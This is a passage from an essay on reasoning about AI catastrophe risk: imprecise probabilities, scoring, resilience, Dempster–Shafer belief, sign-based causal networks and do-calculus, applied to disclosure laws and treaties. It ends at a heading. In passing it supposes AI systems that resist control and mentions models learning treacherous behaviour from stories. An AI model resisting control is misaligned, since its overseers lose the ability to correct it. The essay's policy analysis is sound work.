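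Now suppose her credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The members of her committee expect anything from a gain of $7.50 to a loss of $2.50 on Bet A, so her evidence doesn't settle whether to take it, and the same is true of Bet B. If she may refuse any bet that her evidence leaves unsettled, she may refuse both and end up with nothing, when she could have had $5 by taking both.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. Under one, someone whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 80% bets as if it were the midpoint, 45%. To her, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. But if her evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is surely too vague to justify a price of exactly $45.

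Or she could narrow her range whenever she acts. After refusing Bet A, she would keep only the part of the range in which refusing was right, from 60% to 80%, and would then take Bet B. But her opinion about the rain would change without any new evidence. By the same rule, a man who can't decide between a rain poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

The remaining rules apply to plans or whole sequences of choices, and allow an agent to refuse either bet but not both. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her Bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same whether she refused Bet A a minute ago or never heard of it, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse Bet B in one case but not the other.

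I think this last step is the weakest. Sally knew about both bets from the start, so she could have compared the four possible combinations, and every member of her committee prefers taking both to taking neither. If she picks a combination then and sticks to it, she never gives up the $5 by refusing both. Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors, but breaking a plan can cost Sally a certain $5. He also admits that he has no further argument against someone who thinks it rational to refuse both bets, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range can choose reasonably over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also holds that Elga hasn't established his conclusion.

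The argument does show that people with ranges can't safely take decisions one at a time. A foundation whose credence in rapid AI progress runs from 0.3 to 0.7 might turn down a project that is worthwhile only if progress is rapid, and a month later turn down another that is worthwhile only if progress is slow. Each refusal is defensible, but funding both projects would have been better than funding neither. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that links to Elga's paper and shares its title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, draws a bigger conclusion from it. The post dismisses an argument from unawareness, which concludes that altruists never have grounds to prefer one action to another, because that argument depends on ranges.

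### What happens to a range when evidence arrives

The philosopher Roger White has a different objection. In his example, a woman's credence in some claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes "true" on one and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up.

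The coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads must now equal her credence in the claim. Before the toss her credence in heads was exactly 0.5, so one of the two has to change. Before the toss, a committee member whose credence in the claim is x thinks that "true" can come up either with heads and a true claim (probability 0.5x) or with tails and a false claim (probability 0.5(1 − x)). These add up to 0.5 whatever x is, so seeing "true" is no evidence about the claim, and the member's credence in it stays at x. But the member's credence in heads moves to 0.5x ÷ 0.5 = x. Her credence in heads therefore spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7.

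If the coin had landed with "false" facing up, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, and together these credences would cover the same range. So she knows before looking that she will become less certain about a fair coin whatever she sees. Before looking, she would gladly pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, but afterwards she might refuse it at the same price. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs in this case if one adds Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which roughly requires a person's present credence to match the credence she expects to have later. Topey concludes that Joyce's supporters must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the right credences here are precise.

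Supporters of ranges can point out that by looking, she learns that heads and the claim are either both true or both false, and she knows little about the claim. That explains why her range for heads spreads, but it is still odd that she might be better off not looking. If her credence in the claim were exactly 0.5, she would not have this problem, because her credence in heads would stay at 0.5.

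### Grading a range

Forecasting tournaments depend on proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. Researchers would need something similar to find out who gives good ranges, and the obvious candidates fail. Suppose a forecaster reports a range of 0.3 to 0.7. If the rule uses the Brier score of the point in the range closest to the outcome, everyone can get a perfect score of 0 by reporting 0 to 1. If it uses the farthest point, she gets 0.49 either way, while a report of 0.5 would have got her 0.25, so she does better by hiding her uncertainty. If it uses the midpoint, her range gets the same score as 0.5, so she has no reason to report the range.

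In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. (Under a strictly proper rule, no other report does as well as the honest one.) In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use this theorem to argue that Joyce can't both defend imprecise credences and hold that closeness to the truth makes credences rational.

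A range for a quantity is different from a range of probabilities. A forecaster who says there is a 90% chance that a data centre will use between 800 and 1,200 megawatts has given a precise probability, and researchers can count how often such ranges contain the true value. "The chance of catastrophe is between 2% and 30%" is a range of probabilities, and researchers can't check it that way.

### Are the ends of a range as arbitrary as a point?

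People who use ranges complain that a credence of 12% is arbitrary, since the evidence fits 11% or 13% equally well. But the ends of a range seem arbitrary too, and a critic can ask why it runs from 5% to 30% and not from 4% to 31%. Elga mentions the suggestion that the ends should be vague. Vague ends are realistic but hard to calculate with.

A better answer is that an arbitrary choice can reverse a decision more easily with a single number than with a range. Suppose a minister would support a costly AI law if the risk of catastrophe is above 12% and oppose it if the risk is lower. If she uses a single number, moving from 11.9% to 12.1% turns her from an opponent into a supporter, even if nothing in her evidence favours one number over the other. If she uses a range of 5% to 30%, her estimate doesn't settle the matter, and neither would a range of 4% to 31%. The ends can still matter. If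 her range were 11.9% to 30%, raising the lower end to 12.1% would turn "unsettled" into "support". But a small change in the ends of a range this wide can't turn support directly into opposition.

Critics also suggest that she weight each number in the range by how plausible it is, then take the average. The result is a single number that uses more information than the range alone. Defenders of ranges reply that she has no better grounds for the weights than she had for the original 12%. They are right if she has no idea how to weight the numbers. But most people who say "5% to 30%" think the middle is more plausible than the ends, and that opinion is worth reporting.

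### One number and its resilience

The main alternative to a range is a single number and its *resilience*, which is how little the number would move with new evidence. This preserves the difference between the coin and the urn. If someone thinks every mixture in the urn is equally likely, then drawing one black ball and putting it back should raise her credence in black from 0.5 to 0.67. One more head after 1,000 tosses should raise her credence in heads only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

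Some effective altruists recommend that, in everyday use, people give a precise estimate and say how much they expect it to change with more work. Instead of rounding 12% to "about 10%" to sound modest, a person would say "12%, but with another five hours of work I'd expect to move by about 6 points". Rounding to 10% would introduce an error of one-sixth into any later calculation.

A person's statement of resilience has to be consistent with her probability. If she says 10% and thinks a month of study would move her estimate to either 4% or 28%, she must give 28% a one-in-four chance, because 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% = 10%. If she expects the study to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

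Resilience is especially useful for deciding whether to investigate. The minister who supports the AI law only above 12% should oppose it at 10%. If a month of study has a one-in-four chance of raising her probability to 28%, she has good reason to delay the vote and pay for the study. If she expects it to stay between 9% and 11%, the study can't change her vote.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who maximises expected value should pay the same for a ticket on the coin as for a ticket on the urn, however much their resilience differs, so resilience doesn't justify the common preference for known odds. Defenders of precision can accept this and call the preference a mistake. A harder problem is that resilience depends on which new evidence is considered. If someone has already read everything, their p(doom) may hardly move after another week of reading, but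 may still move a lot if an AI company reports a serious loss of control. Forecasters should therefore say which evidence they mean. They also need to consider their audience, since a stranger who hears "12.4%" may assume that the speaker is an expert.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants policymakers to go beyond probability. His *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) recommends two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

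Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Lohn puts the probability at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

He writes such assessments as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the star they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He then calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), so ignorance drops out. This amounts to assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. It would be as reasonable to assume that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, and so to split I equally between C and N. The probability would then be 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 instead of 1/3. The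 result therefore depends on a choice between assumptions as well as on the evidence.

This choice matters far more for AI risk than for the die. Lohn discusses a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He shows that, mathematically, the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much they think they know against it. The table gives his invented figures, with a last column showing the result of splitting the ignorance equally.

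| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The groups differ by a factor of 250 under Lohn's formula and by a factor of two under an equal split. The sceptics would surely reject the 0.25 in the last column. To explain why, they would have to say what they expect from the things they don't know, which the three numbers do not specify.

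Combining experts' judgements involves further choices. Lohn gives an example with two witnesses. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. The chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.6 falls on the case where both are reliable, which is impossible because they accuse different people. Dempster's rule discards this 0.6 and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance and leaves the Belief at 0.2.

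Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result of combining their judgements depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on the combination rule.

| What the rest of each expert's figure means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
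| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the experts are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The 0.042 is surprising because it is far below both experts' figures. Lohn explains that if two independent experts each have evidence against a catastrophe, their combined evidence against it is stronger. That is true if both experts began at 50%. If both began at 10%, their 15% and 20% are evidence *for* a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem combines them into about 28%. The rule has a starting point of 50% built into it, which few people would choose for the end of the world.

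Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, that none of them is always best, and that Belief and Plausibility may turn out less accurate than probability because analysts have had less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication, so he would still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions, and an expert can answer them in words without using any of the rules. The number for ignorance is harder to defend, because an expert who says that 99.6% of the picture is missing is guessing at the size of something she hasn't seen, whereas the hidden sides of a die can be counted.

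### Grades in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) states uncertainty in words but ties some of them to numbers. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A separate confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The IPCC's 2021 report uses both scales when it says that the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. The confidence ratings show that the evidence against very small warming is firmer than the evidence against very large warming, which "90%" alone would not show.

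Readers can misinterpret a probability term even when it has been defined. They tend to take the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 65 to 75%, which is lower than the IPCC's definition. Undefined terms can also mislead badly, as when President Kennedy misunderstood the "fair chance of success" given to the Bay of Pigs plan. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for ranges of probability, especially when they address the public. Printing the numbers next to the words each time would avoid most misreadings.

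AI companies also grade risks in words. In its 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, Anthropic used "low" and "very low" to grade the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Such a grade can fairly summarise a lot of testing, and a company may have no basis for a figure. But "very low" could cover both 1% and 0.01%, and the difference becomes large as companies release more models. If each of 100 models had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, compared with about 1% if each had a 0.01% chance. A company that can't choose between these figures could still follow the IPCC by giving the full range it means by "very low" and separately grading how much evidence it has.

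## Whether a verbal reason such as "transparency is good" is enough

Many people who recommend a measure against AI risk give a verbal reason, such as "transparency is good", instead of a number or a range. Such a reason is a claim only about whether the measure lowers the risk, not by how much. This kind of claim can be sound. A doctor can tell a smoker that quitting will lower his risk of lung cancer without knowing what that risk is. But "transparency" covers several measures, and each could plausibly raise or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

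### What "transparency" can mean

Some people use "transparency" to mean *interpretability*, research into what happens inside an AI model. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked several AI safety researchers about the branch of this work that tries to find the algorithms a model has learned. One of them, who signed himself Lucius, thinks it could let people detect a deceptive model, but only with far more understanding than anyone has now. He suggests researchers would need to know enough to write by hand a program about as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He also expects people who understood models that well could make them much more powerful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, gives attention as a past example. Long study of this mechanism, by which a language model relates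 words to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements in the models.

Others mean that companies should disclose risks to governments or the public. Disclosure can get a warning to someone with the power to act on it. The commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know the engineers had objected. But people who must publish their results may change their behaviour to make the results look better. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The economist David Dranove and three colleagues found in 2003 that hospitals and surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Similarly, an AI company that must publish every danger it finds might not look as hard for them.

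Transparency can also mean publishing research. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who has students at the University of Melbourne, doubted that AI safety work could speed up enormously without recruiting many academics, who want to publish. Another pointed out that published work helps people who build stronger systems. His example was Hyena, a model design meant to improve on parts of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

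Finally, by "transparency" people may mean that rival companies or countries should know how far along the others are. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which helped justify building more American ones. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. Better information could have calmed that race, but it can also speed up a close one. In some mathematical models of AI races, a developer who learns that a rival is just ahead cuts back on safety to catch up.

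Two people can therefore argue about transparency while one is thinking of accident reports and the other of published research. Asking which measure they mean removes that confusion, but each measure still has both good and bad effects.

### Adding up signs

In *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Wellman worked out what follows from reasons that give only the direction of an effect, and later researchers adopted his method. A qualitative probabilistic network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, each with a sign instead of a number. A plus on the arrow from A to B means that A makes B more likely, or at least no less likely.

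In Wellman's earlier *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, A has a positive influence on B only if B is at least as probable with A as without it, whatever else is the case. Everyday reasons rarely meet this standard. "Exercise is good for you" is false for a man with a broken leg. Wellman handles such cases by attaching a condition to the sign. In his medical example, a cure benefits a patient only if she has the disease. Similarly, interpretability tools may lower the risk only if the company acts on what its researchers find.

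Signs multiply along a path. Suppose that A affects C only through B. Then the change that A makes to the probability of C is

[P(B if A) − P(B if not A)] × [P(C if B) − P(C if not B)].

If a flu shot lowers the chance of flu by 6 percentage points, and flu raises the chance of missing work by 50 points, the shot lowers the chance of missing work by 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 points. Someone who knows only that the shot makes flu less likely and that flu makes missing work more likely can't calculate the 3 points. She can still tell that the shot makes missing work less likely, because a negative effect times a positive one is negative whatever their sizes.

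When two paths lead from the same cause to the same outcome, we add their signs to get the sign of the overall effect. This doesn't always give an answer. Liu and Wellman (1998) give the example of a flu shot in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. The shot improves a person's wellbeing by making flu less likely, but reduces it by causing pain. One path is positive and the other negative, so the signs alone don't determine whether the shot is good for the person.

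| The two signs | One after the other on a path | On two separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | unknown |
| unknown and either + or − | unknown | unknown |

The last row shows that when one effect has an unknown sign, the effects that depend on it can have unknown signs too. If a person's choice about seeing a doctor depends on how the shot affects her wellbeing, we can't determine that choice from the signs either.

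"Unknown" doesn't mean that the effects cancel out. The flu shot has a definite overall effect, and someone with the right numbers could calculate it. Liu and Wellman proved that, in the worst case, finding the sign when paths conflict can be as hard as calculating the probabilities. So, contrary to a common assumption, judging whether a measure helps isn't always easier than judging how much it helps. It is easier when the paths agree, but when they conflict, the sign depends on the sizes of the effects.

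Numbers for only some of the variables are sometimes enough to show whether an effect is positive or negative. Liu and Wellman generated thousands of random networks that had definite answers, and applied numbers to one variable after another until the sign became clear. On average this took between 70% and 86% of the steps of a full calculation, and it saved the most steps in networks with few arrows.

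### A disclosure law as a network

Suppose a legislature requires AI companies to publish their safety test results. The table shows three ways this could affect the risk of catastrophe.

| Path from the law to the risk of catastrophe | Signs of the links | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The law informs regulators, informed regulators block more dangerous releases, and blocking them lowers the risk | +, +, − | Lowers it |
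| The law discourages companies from testing, and testing lowers the risk | −, − | Raises it |
| The law shows companies how far their rivals have got, this makes them hurry, and hurrying raises the risk | +, +, + | Raises it |

A supporter of the law may defend the first path and an opponent the second, and both may be right about every link. The net sign is still unknown, because one path is a minus and the other a plus. More correct reasons wouldn't help. If the supporter added that the law would also help journalists expose careless companies, and everyone agreed, the net sign would stay unknown, because a minus added to an unknown gives an unknown. Debates about AI policy often go this way, with each side listing true considerations and wondering why the other isn't persuaded.

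### Measures that may have backfired

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because people in AI safety had worried on Twitter that interpretability research had led to a gain in capabilities through H3, a new design for language models. They think there is no general answer to whether such research could advance what AI systems can do faster than it advances people's ability to control them. The same insight that makes a tool useful for safety is likely to make it useful for building stronger models, so the absence of large gains so far may only mean that the tools aren't good yet. They also warn that a few publications will probably account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless. They recommend showing risky work first to a small group of trusted people and publishing the rest widely.

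Several of the researchers they asked thought the worry was exaggerated. One, who gave his name only as Richard, said that publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good. Neel Nanda thought researchers should avoid work that would directly help build stronger models, but that tracking the indirect effects was too hard and would paralyse the field. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them perform worse. Nate Soares disagreed. If he could coordinate everyone, he would have interpretability researchers share their results only among themselves and commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

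Chan later commented on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3. As far as he knew, interpretability research had not produced any lasting advance in AI capabilities. He added that one such advance could matter a great deal, and that each case is weak evidence either way because so few advances last.

Hardly anyone in this exchange denied that publishing has both good and bad effects. They disagreed about how large those effects are, and some began to estimate them. One commenter argued that because far more people work on making AI stronger than on interpretability, a published result speeds up interpretability proportionally more. Another guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of AI progress by about 10%, and the probability of extinction by between 0.1% and 1%. Another preferred a world in which AI capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone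 who trained a model could easily look inside it. These are rough guesses, but they address the size of the effects, which the verbal reasons left open.

Early warnings about advanced AI may also have backfired. People who warned about superintelligence in the 2000s wanted developers to be careful. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Some researchers also worry that AI models learn from the many published stories about treacherous AI.

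Altman isn't neutral, since Yudkowsky is one of the harshest critics of companies like his. There are two stronger replies. Neural networks were becoming commercially valuable by the early 2010s, so large AI companies would probably have appeared anyway, and the warnings also recruited many of the people who now work on safety. The net effect depends on how much earlier the companies started because of the warnings and how much less safety work there would have been without them. We can't test either directly, but anyone who thought in 2005 that raising the alarm could only help was overlooking at least one important way it could do harm.

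Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development distinguishes several kinds of openness, which allowed him to judge some of them without claiming to know whether openness is good or bad overall. He thought that openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term, and that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was plausibly good in the long term as well. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities, because it could leave the leading developers so close together that none of them could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. He also discussed the usual reply, that secrecy is dangerous too because it may leave a small group in control of a powerful technology with nobody outside able to check its work.

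### Sceptics' claims about sign

People who distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe also make claims about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that restrictions on AI development would probably raise it, but in their essay for AI as Normal Technology they left the argument for later. They gave it in 2025, arguing that keeping powerful AI in few hands creates single points of failure and makes society less able to cope when something goes wrong.

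That path is reasonable, but restrictions might also lower the risk by delaying dangerous systems until researchers know how to control them. In a comment on the original essay, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if forecasts are as unreliable as they say. He thought the uncertainty weakened the case on both sides, and he didn't claim that restrictions were right. In Wellman's terms, the net sign of a restriction's effect on risk is unknown until someone compares the paths.

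Narayanan and Kapoor could appeal to their view that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom, but that view gives no reason to think that restrictions raise the risk.

Englander also wanted the recommended policies to help if the risk is high, not only if it is negligible. Suppose a government pays companies to release their most capable models for anyone to modify. This would help hospitals and small businesses and do little harm if the risk is negligible, but it could be a disaster if the risk is high. A policy has to do well in both cases before a government can ignore how high the risk is.

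### When words are enough

Verbal reasons still settle many questions. In Wellman's medical example, a patient may have a disease. A treatment may cure it but has side effects, and a test gives some indication of the disease but carries its own risk. The doctor has eight possible strategies, and the signs of these effects (positive or negative) are enough to rule out five without any numbers. For example, testing the patient and then treating her whatever the result is worse than treating her without the test, because the test adds a risk and doesn't change the treatment. That leaves doing nothing, treating without testing, and testing first and treating only if the result is positive.

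A law that requires AI companies to file safety reports, but gives nobody the staff or authority to act on them, is like testing and then ignoring the result. Unless writing the reports makes companies more careful, the law has costs without its main benefit. Someone can prefer no law, or a law that pays for inspectors, without estimating any probability.

A verbal reason is enough to endorse a measure when all the known paths by which it could affect the outcome lead in the same direction. If a company has no rule about whom an engineer should call when an AI system starts behaving dangerously, it should make one, because the benefit is obvious and it is hard to see how the rule could contribute to a catastrophe. But people can overlook a path. Campaigners who persuade people that pigs are intelligent might expect only good to come of it, until they notice that some people will eat chicken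 instead, and that it takes dozens of chickens to replace one pig. The best precaution is to ask an opponent of the measure to name a path to harm, since supporters are badly placed to think of one. This works much better for an emergency contact rule than for a treaty on superintelligence, where paths that nobody has imagined could matter more than the known ones.

A verbal reason is also enough when one path clearly outweighs the others. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but they save far more people than they kill, so we can recommend them without knowing the exact ratio. Renooij and van der Gaag (1999), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, make this idea precise by marking each arrow in a network as strong or weak. A strong arrow changes a probability by at least 0.30, and a weak one by at most 0.30. In their example, antibiotics make typhoid less likely, and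 typhoid causes diarrhoea, but antibiotics also disturb gut bacteria, which can cause diarrhoea too. Both arrows on the typhoid path are strong, so that path lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Both arrows on the other path are weak, so it raises the chance by at most 0.09. Antibiotics therefore can't make diarrhoea more likely overall.

The same arithmetic weakens long arguments. Two strong arrows in a row guarantee an effect of only 0.09, which a single weak arrow of 0.2 would outweigh. Suppose someone argues that disclosure alarms the public, a worried public moves legislators, legislators fund inspectors, and inspectors stop a dangerous release. Even if all four links were strong by this standard, they would guarantee an effect of only 0.3⁴, or less than one percentage point, and a short path in the other direction could easily outweigh that.

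Verbal reasons may also justify a step that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. They still don't show whether the step helps or harms, but a mistake does little harm. A researcher who is unsure about a result can show it to a few colleagues for six months and publish it afterwards, but she can't withdraw it once others have copied it. Nanda's worry about paralysis still applies, because a field that delays every paper by six months will learn more slowly. Reversibility also helps only if someone would notice that the step was going wrong. Nobody can observe the probability of catastrophe, so a legislature would have to track something it can observe, such as how many tests companies run.

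The law that makes companies publish all their safety tests does poorly on these conditions. Its known effects on safety conflict. Supporters might argue that publication would help rivals little, because rivals already learn plenty from each other's products, but they have no similar answer to the worry that companies will test less. Repealing the law also wouldn't undo what rivals had learned from the published tests.

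Drawing the paths suggests how to improve it. If companies report to a regulator in confidence, rivals learn much less. If the law also specifies which tests companies must run, they can't avoid bad news by testing less. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots can report safety problems in confidence, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI companies would reduce the incentive to hide an accident, and would be cheap to run and easy to end.

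Some paths would still raise the risk. A regulator might take a lack of reports as a sign of safety, reports might leak, and paperwork might favour the largest companies. These look weaker than the benefit of learning about accidents early, so a legislator could reasonably vote for confidential accident reporting on verbal reasons alone. She would have more trouble deciding how much to spend on it. The scheme might lower the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points or by a hundredth of a point. If the same money could pay for safety research instead, she can't choose between the two just by knowing that the scheme lowers the risk.

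## What a causal model needs in order to settle sign and size

To choose between confidential accident reporting and safety research, the legislator needs to know the *effect* of each on the risk of catastrophe. For the reporting scheme, that is the risk if the government adopts it minus the risk if it doesn't. A negative difference means the scheme lowers the risk. It is easy to subtract the wrong probabilities when calculating this difference.

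### Observing and intervening

A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(rain | barometer low) for the probability of rain when someone finds the barometer low, and P(rain | do(barometer low)) for the probability of rain when someone has set it low. The second probability equals the probability of rain before anyone touched the needle. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses this example but wrongly concludes that the second probability should be zero.

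A causal model gives each variable an equation that determines it from its causes. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other equations alone. The effect of a policy on the risk of catastrophe is therefore

effect = P(catastrophe | do(policy)) − P(catastrophe | do(no policy)).

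People who give action-conditional probabilities can easily report P(catastrophe | policy) instead. Suppose a forecaster assessing a treaty that restricts AI gives a 30% chance that AI will turn out alarming, with frequent accidents and systems that resist control, and a 70% chance that it will be fairly calm. These figures are invented.

| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |
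| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 40% | 4% |

The treaty halves the risk in both worlds. But governments mostly sign it in the alarming world, so the probability of catastrophe is about 16% given that they sign and about 7% given that they don't. Someone who heard only those two numbers would think the treaty more than doubled the risk. To find the effect, the forecaster has to imagine governments signing in both worlds, which gives a risk of 7.4%, and then refusing in both worlds, which gives 14.8%.

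Knowing how often treaties and catastrophes occur together isn't enough to work out a treaty's effect on risk. As *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains, the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model that produced the probabilities, and the probabilities alone don't determine it. Someone who also knew which world each treaty belonged to could work out the effect, because only alarm influences whether governments sign in this example. She would compare the risk with and without a treaty in each world, then weight the two comparisons by 30% and 70%.

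Nobody has statistics on many worlds, so forecasters in AI policy make the mistake when they imagine futures. A forecaster who imagines a strict treaty is likely to imagine a world where something has already gone badly wrong.

The "do" operator is also harder to interpret for treaties than for barometers. Frightened governments will probably enforce a treaty better than governments that signed under diplomatic pressure, so "do(treaty)" may stand for several actions with different effects. A forecaster can deal with this by describing the action more fully, including who signs the treaty and who enforces it.

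### What the model has to state

To calculate the effect of a measure on the risk of an AI catastrophe, a model needs at least the following:

- An outcome with a date, such as an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a billion people before 2050.
- The action and what happens otherwise. A law that makes companies publish their safety tests may look good beside no law and bad beside a scheme of confidential reports.
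- The variables between the action and the outcome, such as how many dangerous flaws AI systems have and how often someone finds them before release.
- The size of each link. "Publication helps people find flaws" gives only a direction.
- How other people react, including rival companies, foreign governments and the company that has to obey the law.

In the network for the disclosure law, companies' reactions made the signs conflict. Putting numbers on the links resolves the conflict.

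### A disclosure law in numbers

Suppose an AI company is about to release a powerful system. The chance that the system has a dangerous flaw is 0.2, and if it has one, the chance that everybody misses it before release is 0.5. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A law now makes companies publish their safety tests. Outside researchers catch more flaws, which cuts the chance of missing one by 0.1, to 0.4. But rivals also see how close they are to one another and hurry, which raises the chance of a flaw by some amount b. The risk with the law is

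(0.2 + b) × 0.4,

so the effect of the law is 0.4b − 0.02.

| Increase in the chance of a flaw (b) | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.088 | lowers the risk by 1.2 points |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.100 | none |
| 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.112 | raises the risk by 1.2 points |

A supporter who thinks b is 0.02 and an opponent who thinks it is 0.08 can agree on every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about whether the law helps, because that depends on b. They agree on the risk without the law, so comparing their p(doom) figures would not reveal the disagreement.

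The law cuts the chance of missing a flaw by a fifth, so it reduces the total risk as long as hurrying raises the chance of a flaw by less than a quarter, however dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.002 instead of 0.2, and the total risk at 0.001, should reach the same verdict if she accepts the same proportional changes. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a person can judge changes in the odds without knowing the odds. But by her estimate the law reduces the risk by only a hundredth as much, and she could reasonably decide that it isn't worth the money. People comparing estimates also have to check that they mean proportional changes. If she thinks that hurrying adds the same 0.02 to her 0.002, the law makes the total risk almost nine times as high.

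A legislator who is unsure about b can use her average estimate, because the risk rises linearly with b. If she thinks 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 are equally likely, she expects the law to leave the risk unchanged on average. But the law could raise or lower the risk by 1.2 points, so she has good reason to find out more about b before voting.

The sign of the law's effect can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a confidential scheme would cut the chance of missing a flaw by only 0.07, because fewer people would see the reports, but would cause no racing. The risk would be 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086. If b is 0.02, the risk under the disclosure law is 0.088, which is lower than with no law but higher than under the confidential scheme.

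This assumes that hurrying affects only the number of flaws. If it also gives outside researchers less time to look for them, publication might cut the chance of missing a flaw by 0.05 instead of 0.1. The value of b at which the law stops helping would then fall from 0.05 to about 0.02, leaving the supporter with a very weak case. A critic can propose adding this effect to the model as another arrow, and both sides can see how much it changes the result.

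### Where the racing term comes from

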